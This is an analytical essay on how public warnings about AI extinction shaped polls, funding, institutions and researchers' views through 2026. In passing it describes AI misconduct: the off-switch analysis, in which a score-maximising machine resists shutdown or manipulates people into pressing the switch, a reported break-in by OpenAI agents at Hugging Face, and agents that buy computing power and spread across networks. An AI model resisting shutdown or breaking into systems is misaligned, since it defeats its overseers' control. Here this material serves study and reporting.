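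A comparison of two points three years apart cannot show when the change happened, so it cannot show whether President Trump, who called himself the Hoax Buster that month, caused it. If conservatives had believed him, they might have become less worried, but they did not. In Politico's poll, 60 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. The parties differed more over the seriousness of AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called them very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September.

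The only repeated poll question that covers the weeks of Coxon's posts and the publicity around them is Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 percent said more harm. The share was 55 percent in a March 2026 release with nearly the same title as September's, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53 percent at the end of September. Americans had soured on AI well before Coxon resigned, and the most intense coverage that warnings about superintelligence had ever received did not make them more pessimistic about its effect on their daily lives. The coverage may still have made them more afraid of extinction, but no pollster asked the same extinction question just before and just after the resignation, so there is no way to tell.

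### Why so few people act on it

The Argument's pollsters also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 percent named AI. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Since 27 percent thought extinction likely in total, only about 2 percent both thought it likely and named AI. Most of the voters who named AI must have had another concern in mind, probably jobs.

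It is unfair to say that these voters don't care about AI, because the poll let them name only two issues, and someone worried about rent and healthcare would have used both choices. The poll also predates the July break-ins and the September uproar, so AI may have become more salient to voters since. Still, it is odd that someone who thinks everyone will probably die would name two other issues first.

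Part of the explanation may be that people expect AI to affect society more than it affects them. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 61 percent thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 percent thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Forty-six percent expected bad effects on society, and 28 percent expected bad effects on themselves. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compared the situation with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was already unpopular in theory, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

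Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that extinction was the weakest theme in their message tests, give a related reason. They write that stories of extinction lack "self-referential anchors", meaning that nothing in them connects with the listener's own life. By contrast, a parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot, and an accountant can picture losing a job. This explanation is plausible, but message tests cannot establish why a message works.

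Another reason is that many people fear what humans will do with AI more than AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Someone in the larger group can say that AI might threaten human survival and be thinking of a terrorist or a foreign government using it. The 73 percent in Quinnipiac's headline therefore includes many people who may not accept the warning about superintelligence.

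Protests against AI, including the march in London in February 2026, have been tiny compared with the majorities in the polls, though those polls are nearly all American and are weak evidence of what Londoners think. People who stayed at home may still have been sincere, since marching takes an afternoon rather than the seconds needed to answer a pollster, and one more marcher makes hardly any difference. Similarly, two-thirds of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but very few of them campaign for disarmament.

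People readily support restrictions on AI when polled. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The share who want AI stopped depends on the choices offered. When Quinnipiac gave four options, including slowing down, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. When Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48 percent chose the pause. In November, Blue Rose Research asked about 2,000 Americans whether they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 58 percent said they would.

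This support does not imply agreement with the warnings. The writer Ruxandra Teslo points out in *Building an unpopular world* (2026) that Blue Rose had asked about the futures AI companies hope for, in which nobody dies. Sixty-five percent rejected a world without work, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. People with these views have reason to push the button even if they think the risk of extinction is zero.

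A poll of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette addressed the subject more directly, defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) presented these views as a possible influence on the midterm elections. But people can oppose superintelligence without choosing a candidate because of it, judging by The Argument's 6 percent figure.

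### Whom people believe

In Quinnipiac's poll, 45 percent of respondents said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, 29 percent said they trusted them "not so much", and only 3 percent said they trusted them a lot. Two weeks earlier, about half of Politico's respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought such warnings were marketing.

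These results are about different things, so they do not contradict each other. One can believe that Dario Amodei is truly afraid and still not trust him with the technology. His fear may even be the reason for the distrust, since he is building what he says he is afraid of. About one person in four saw the warnings as a sales pitch, which is evidence against the theory that the public as a whole sees them that way. But it does not follow that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", as Landymore concluded from the same poll, because people can believe that a warning is sincere without believing that it is correct.

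Neither result measures how the public regards Hinton, or an employee who resigns, because both questions were about company leaders. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated short scenarios drawn from a set of 71, which included AI coming to see humans as a threat. Overall, the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. This suggests that people don't simply adopt the average expert's opinion. They may be listening to the most worried experts, who get more coverage, or to no experts at all.

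The consultancy Engagious tested the warnings more directly, in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July 2026, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

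For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack. It reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering. The attack had been public for a month, but most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Coxon's reluctance to dwell on the attack when Wired asked him about it may therefore have been a mistake if he wanted to persuade people.

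Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for regulation, and its method was informal. Between the rounds, it also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the complaint that it is "dehumanizing" and acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. The groups also supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so frightening them may not have been necessary.

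### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. People could fill in the same anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to hold them back.

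*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent after an hour's conversation, although most respondents did not change their answers. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after surveys of 89. Of these, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose by 20 points because people chose from seven ranges, which the researchers converted to midpoints, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

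The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Ten experts are too few to show anything, since the 20 percent whose estimates fell were only two people. The newcomers had started with roughly the same estimates as everyone else, although they had heard little of the argument. Some of them may have picked the 40–60 percent range, labelled "roughly a coin flip", because they had no idea. If so, they mostly formed an opinion at the event rather than changing one they already held.

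This audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the wording of the one-sentence statement of 2023. Seventy percent of American voters had agreed with it in a YouGov poll that July, as had about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The starting estimate of 50 percent was also ten times the median that AI researchers had given in 2023.

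Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. They had no comparison group and did not ask people again a month later. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring, which readers can see from the names on the paper.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Neither the Harvard study nor Hoes and Gilardi's can test whether a famous name makes a warning more convincing, though editors have chosen speakers on that assumption for decades. Everyone in the Harvard study heard the same speaker in the same hall. Hoes and Gilardi varied what their participants read about AI, but not who gave the warning.

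A small part of YouGov's second poll in April 2023 came closest to a proper test of whether hearing a warning changes opinion. YouGov randomly divided the 1,000 respondents into three groups and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. One group got only the question. Another first read that more than 1,000 "technology leaders" had signed a letter calling for a pause, and why. A third read about the letter and what its critics said. Support in the three groups was 57, 61 and 60 percent, respectively.

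In YouGov's poll, support for a pause was four points higher among people told about the letter from a thousand technology leaders than among those who were not. With around 330 people in each group, a difference of up to about 7 points could easily arise by chance, so the leaders might have had no effect or a fairly large one. Some people who were not told about the letter had presumably heard of it already, which could have reduced the difference. Those who were told also read the leaders' reasons, which could account for even a large effect. Support for a pause also doesn't show that people expect extinction, since many favour a pause without expecting it.

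The effect of a speaker's eminence on public beliefs about superintelligence is largely untested. A better experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could give several thousand people the same paragraph of warning and attribute it at random to a Nobel laureate, a chief executive, an engineer who had just resigned, a famous physicist or no one. They could ask readers how likely the danger seemed, then ask again some weeks later, since Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that people forget where a message came from.

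## How the coverage affected what experts study and say

Press coverage of the warnings may have changed what AI researchers study and what they are willing to say. It could lead donors to pay for research on the danger, and professional bodies or governments to set up institutions to study it. It could also affect researchers' willingness to speak, since one who mentions extinction may look brave, foolish or ordinary depending on what the press has been printing.

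The simpler explanation for researchers' interest is that AI improved. They might have taken up the subject because machines began to recognise faces, write essays and break into computers, even without any press coverage. Bart Selman gave roughly this reason when explaining why many of his colleagues changed their minds after 2009.

Good evidence that publicity brought in new money would be a donor who gave because of a warning, and research that nobody else would have funded. Advances in AI also attract money, but mostly for improving AI further. For an institution, the evidence would be founders who cite public concern, or a decision they made when AI was not advancing. If publicity made speaking out less risky, then within days or weeks of some people doing so, others should start saying in public what they already believed, which is too fast for advances in AI to be the cause.

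### Stanford's hundred-year study

The clearest case of public attention leading to a new institution began before the famous warnings. In 2008, AAAI set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, citing media discussion as one of its reasons. The breakthrough in neural networks came four years later, so better AI can hardly explain the decision. Eric Horvitz, who chaired the panel, later funded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford announced in December 2014. AI100 returns to the same questions every five years.

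Public anxiety had helped to create the programme. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. The 17-member study panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and contrasted this with the more fantastic predictions in the popular press.

The panel was looking ahead only to 2030, and its reason was that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to soon. That is a fair answer to the headlines of 2014 but a weak one to Nick Bostrom, who had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

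Ten years later the tone had changed. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) carries a notice for the programme's third report, which describes AI as a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance". The change seems to owe more to the technology than to the press, since AI has advanced faster than expected. However, the notice's examples are battlefield targeting and synthetic media, not superintelligence.

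Members of the programme conceived the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) records. This is at least one effect of the programme that one would not have predicted from its founders' worries.

### Musk's $10 million

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and some of the people warning about AI. It kept journalists out so participants could talk candidly. The institute then published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter said that AI systems must do what people want, and did not mention extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed it, but no famous letter since has had all three signatures.

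On 15 January, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded 37 of them a total of about $7 million. The money came from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz.

This is good evidence that a warning can attract research funding. Advances in AI alone would not have led the head of a car company to pay academics to study how to control it. But Musk influenced the coverage more than it influenced him. Bostrom's book and private conversations probably did more to persuade him than newspapers did, since he had recommended the book in August 2014, before most of the headlines.

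It is harder to say whether the research would have happened anyway. One of the largest grants, $1.5 million, was for a new centre on AI strategy that Bostrom would lead, which an ordinary science funder probably would not have paid for in 2015. Other grants went to established researchers for work close to what they already did. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, received one for making machine learning systems detect unfamiliar inputs. Researchers already working on reliability had an incentive to describe it as safety work when funding for safety was available.

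In their history of the field, Burden and colleagues write only that the publicity for Bostrom's book "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding. They give advances in neural networks as the other reason, and describe how those advances also changed the research.

Before about 2014 the work was mostly theoretical. Nate Soares and colleagues, for example, analysed a machine with an off switch that acts to get the highest possible score. The machine will resist being switched off if that scores too low, and will try to get people to press the switch if it scores too high. If the designers balance the scores so that the machine gets the same score either way, it may take large risks and cause its own shutdown whenever things go less than perfectly. Researchers could study this without a working AI, and no suitable one existed. Later researchers could run experiments on real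 systems. Publicity may have helped fund their work, but what they studied depended largely on progress in AI.

People also found the subject outside newspapers. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a sociological study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and that draws many of its ideas from effective altruism. A student who came in through a forum and took a job funded by a sympathetic donor might never have read an article about killer robots.

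### OpenAI and the trouble with the simpler explanation

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory. That February, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he had recommended Bostrom's book. In May he gave Musk a more competitive reason for starting a laboratory, in an email that their later lawsuit made public. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

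Both explanations seem necessary. There was a race for Google to win only because neural networks were improving quickly, and the founders had more reason to mind Google winning it because they had been reading and repeating the warnings.

OpenAI also makes the two explanations hard to separate. Its later models, including ChatGPT, are a large part of what people mean when they say that AI improved, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic. If the warnings helped to create OpenAI, they also helped to produce the progress that later convinced other researchers of the danger. We can only guess how much they helped. Google's researchers had already invented the design that ChatGPT uses, so someone else would probably have built something like it before long.

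### From a taskforce to the Bletchley summit

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose AI models. Its purpose was partly safety and partly to make sure that Britain could build such models and use them widely. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, the investor who had written the Financial Times essay on "God-like AI", to lead it. On 7 June, eight days after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety.

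The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

Press coverage seems to have led the taskforce to concentrate on danger between April and November. AI progressed too little in those months to explain the change. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and no company released a clearly better model before the summit. After the one-sentence statement appeared, Sunak said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks like pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at it carefully.

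The effect of the coverage is hard to isolate, though. People may have taken a few months to grasp GPT-4's significance. Sunak had also met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, and they could have persuaded him without the press coverage. The meeting, the statement and the headlines all came within about a week.

Whatever led to the institute's creation, it has probably done more to change what people study than any other result of the 2023 warnings. It pays researchers to find out what new models can do, as it did with Mythos, and it continued to do so after politicians lost interest in the risk of extinction.

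### Keeping the subject at a distance

Sensational coverage might also have driven researchers away from the subject. The organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting evidently thought reporters would make it harder to talk. In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz wrote an article for Communications of the ACM, the computing profession's main magazine, because famous people had been warning about the risks of AI. Most of it covered familiar problems such as software bugs and cyberattacks.

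The following June, Amodei, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They turned the subject into engineering questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. They wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in extreme scenarios, which they said tended to make the discussion speculative. The paper became one of the best known in the field. They seem to have been trying to make safety respectable by keeping away from the headlines, but they were still taking the subject up.

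Researchers who left the subject alone mostly gave other reasons, many of which Yampolskiy and Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean collected. Some thought superintelligence was too far off to be worth studying, and others thought nobody could usefully study the safety of a machine that did not exist. Michael Littman, a computer scientist who later chaired the second Stanford panel, compared proposing specific safeguards to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on a poll of researchers, quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's similar principle that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it.

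A researcher could hold these views without being influenced by newspaper pictures of the Terminator. But a researcher who was afraid of looking silly would probably have given the same reasons, since hardly anyone admits to that fear in print. Sensational coverage probably did put some researchers off studying the subject, but nobody has shown that it put off many, and the belief that it was "too early to study" explains the neglect well enough.

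### The cost of speaking inside the companies

Coverage had a clearer effect on company employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been making departing staff promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said it would release them from the promise. The news story, rather than any advance in AI, reduced the financial risk of speaking out.

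The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. Everyone who signed it while still working at OpenAI did so anonymously. Two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement on slowing AI down. The comparison is a little unfair because the second text criticized the companies less. Still, it is much easier for a junior colleague to sign when the chief scientist has done so publicly.

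The comments that signatories left under the statement support both explanations. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it, so nobody has to worry about being the only one to bring it up. Stephanie Chan wrote instead that the pace of the technology had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. But she also pointed out that many prominent AI leaders had already said publicly that they wanted the ability to slow down.

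The timing of the replies to Jacob Coxon's resignation that September is more telling. Evan Hubinger replied within about 80 minutes. By 10 September Christiano had said that there was a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In 2016 he had thought extreme scenarios unnecessary for discussing accidents. Models did not improve noticeably in the two days after Coxon's first post, so what had changed was the occasion to speak. The quick replies also fit Coxon's complaint that senior people chose milder words for the press. But they do not show when Christiano or anyone else came to believe what they said, and the ten years of AI progress since 2016 are enough to change a person's mind.

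It is harder to tell whether Dean Ball changed his mind, or why. In October 2025 he dismissed the statement against superintelligence because nobody could turn it into policy. By September 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay in which he wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". He worried most about AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Between the two remarks, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, and Ball joined the company. He may not have changed his mind at all, because his earlier objection was not about whether AI is dangerous.

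### What surveys asked researchers

People who speak up are not typical of their profession, so it is useful to survey researchers directly. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups, including the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most jobs at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. Respondents gave catastrophe 18 percent on average, while the most-cited authors gave it 8 percent.

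Etzioni surveyed AAAI fellows in 2016 partly because he distrusted those results. He complained that Müller and Bostrom had drawn on unrepresentative groups. This was a fair complaint, because two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory or the future of general AI, where people who take it seriously are bound to be common. But his survey's only question was about dates, so it could not correct their figures on danger.

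The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, which surveyed authors of papers at leading conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It borrowed the five outcomes and called the worst one "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly conference authors, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The largest survey is by social scientists at University College London (UCL), reported in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*

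| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Result on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | Mean 18% chance of existential catastrophe |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | Did not ask |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | 9% thought AI's risks outnumbered its benefits |
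| Field, 2025 | 111 | 10% | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The 18 percent figure in the table is a mean, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the later figures are medians. The surveys also covered different people, so the drop from 18 percent to 5 percent does not show that fear fell after 2013. Only the three AI Impacts surveys used the same question with similar groups, though the 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the earlier two.

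Those three surveys are the best evidence on whether coverage changed researchers' beliefs about the danger, and they suggest that the typical belief did not change. The median stayed at 5 percent from 2016 to 2022 and was still 5 percent in the autumn of 2023, after Hinton's resignation, the two open letters and TIME's cover on the end of humanity. The series starts too late to show any effect of Hawking's and Musk's warnings, but Müller and Bostrom asked before those warnings made headlines, and leading authors already gave catastrophe an average chance of 8 percent. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so that number is shaky. A median can also stay the same while many individual answers change, and 5 percent is the sort of round number that people pick when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

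Researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people in every task changed, and the timing of the change fits advances in the technology better than press coverage. In 2016, their combined forecast gave an even chance of this happening by 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports a date of 2059, only two years earlier, after six more years of warnings that included Musk's 2017 speech to the state governors. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the forecast date was 2047.

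Support for safety research rose earlier. In 2016, 49 percent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority. Grace reports that the figure was 69 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT, and it was about 70 percent in 2023. Researchers thought disaster no more likely in 2022 than in 2016, so a growing fear of it doesn't explain the increase. The grants and new institutions may have helped by making safety a normal research topic. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, and by 2022 researchers had plenty of everyday failures to worry about, so publicity about extinction may explain little of the increase.

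### The fight over the 5 percent

The 2023 survey itself became news. Semafor reported in *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance", but the majority had said 5 percent or more. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10 percent or higher.

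Critics thought the survey had manufactured the worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking for the probability of extinction makes it seem like a real possibility. It also reported that Dietterich had declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions. He had accepted one of the 2015 grants, so a researcher could evidently take Musk's money for safety research and still refuse to answer a question about extinction.

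AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four wordings. Three produced a median of 5 percent and one produced 10 percent. This answers the complaint that one badly worded question was responsible for the result, but every version named extinction, or something like it, and asked for a number. Naming it may raise researchers' concern, as YouGov suspected it did with the public.

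The UCL team avoided this problem by asking, "What worries you most about AI?", and letting people answer in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* sums up the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent of the survey's respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks.

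The two surveys contradict each other much less than their headlines do. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Someone with those views would tell UCL that AI has more benefits than risks, and might well name misinformation as their biggest worry. Asking people what worries them most shows which danger is foremost in their minds, but they may take other dangers seriously too. The Argument found the same thing among American voters.

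The UCL survey has its own weakness, a low response rate. It got 4,000 replies, more than any other survey, but according to AI Impacts only 4 percent of the people it approached took part, compared with 15 percent for AI Impacts' own survey. The result therefore depends heavily on who chose to answer, and the large number of replies doesn't correct for that.

Field's results are also mixed. Of the 111 respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42 percent thought AI scientists that outperform humans were too far away to be worth worrying about. Some respondents must have agreed with statements that seem to conflict.

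Field also found that the least worried researchers knew least about the arguments. The paper's example is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with almost any goal will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field reports in the summary that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of it. But in the detailed results, 63 percent had at most heard of it, which means at least 37 percent had heard of it, so the two figures can't both be right.

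Field concludes that explaining the basic ideas better could change minds. It might, but worry could just as well lead people to learn the ideas, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship programme where Field ran the survey.

### The survey of November 2026

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published on 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most powerful models. Sandle took this as a sign that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

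It already extended beyond them in 2022, judging by the 69 percent who wanted more priority for safety that year. Majority support for slowing down looks new. The closest earlier figure is from 2023, when AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate and about 38 percent chose a faster one.

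The two questions are too different to show how far opinion moved. Someone could want faster progress in AI for medicine and still want Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want companies to take more care with people who want AI development to end. The survey also can't show what caused any shift. It came out two months after Coxon's resignation and four months after the Hugging Face break-in, so its respondents had lived through both the events and the coverage.

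Following the same people over time is a better way to measure change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* does this with computer scientists, economists and other experts, who answer new questions every month and repeat some old ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who rated "the technology of the century" as the most likely outcome for AI rose from 38 percent in the first round to 53 percent in the eighth, though three-quarters of the participants hardly changed their forecasts. The question was about AI's importance, and someone can expect AI to matter as much as electricity without expecting it to kill anyone.

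Some surveys are not meant to represent the profession. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people from a 2026 meeting on existential risk, and a commenter pointed out that it left out whole groups of people who care about the subject, such as those around Yudkowsky's institute. Its results describe the people at that meeting, and an editor who presented them as the opinion of "AI experts" would repeat the mistake that critics saw in Müller and Bostrom's conference groups.

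### Good's idea becomes a research subject

The most visible change in what researchers study concerns the intelligence explosion. In 2009 the AAAI panel was sceptical of the idea, and some members wanted only a better definition of it. By 2026 ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was hosting a workshop on AI that improves itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy institute CSET, begins with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and discusses whether researchers' current use of AI in their own work is the start of one. Some of the people it describes think so, while others see AI only as a useful tool for humans.

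In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that recursive self-improvement had always been an abstract, futuristic idea until AI became good enough at programming, mathematics and research to make it plausible. He uses game theory to examine when one party should start such a process if a rival faces the same choice, and argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out.

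Interviews with researchers also suggest that the technology did more than the coverage to influence what experts say. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews took place a year before Coxon's posts, when journalists were mostly writing about AI as a race for investment. The researchers were a small, selected group, so the result can't be generalized to the whole field.

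In the interviews, researchers at the companies also took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Describing the interviews in the newsletter The Attack Surface in August 2026, Field said that the subject regularly reached the chief executive at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while people in universities discussed it less and were more skeptical.

Academics and company researchers see the same headlines, so coverage is a poor explanation for the gap between them. Company researchers work with unreleased models, so they may know something the academics don't. They also have a financial stake in the outcome and work with colleagues who agree with them, which could bias their views.
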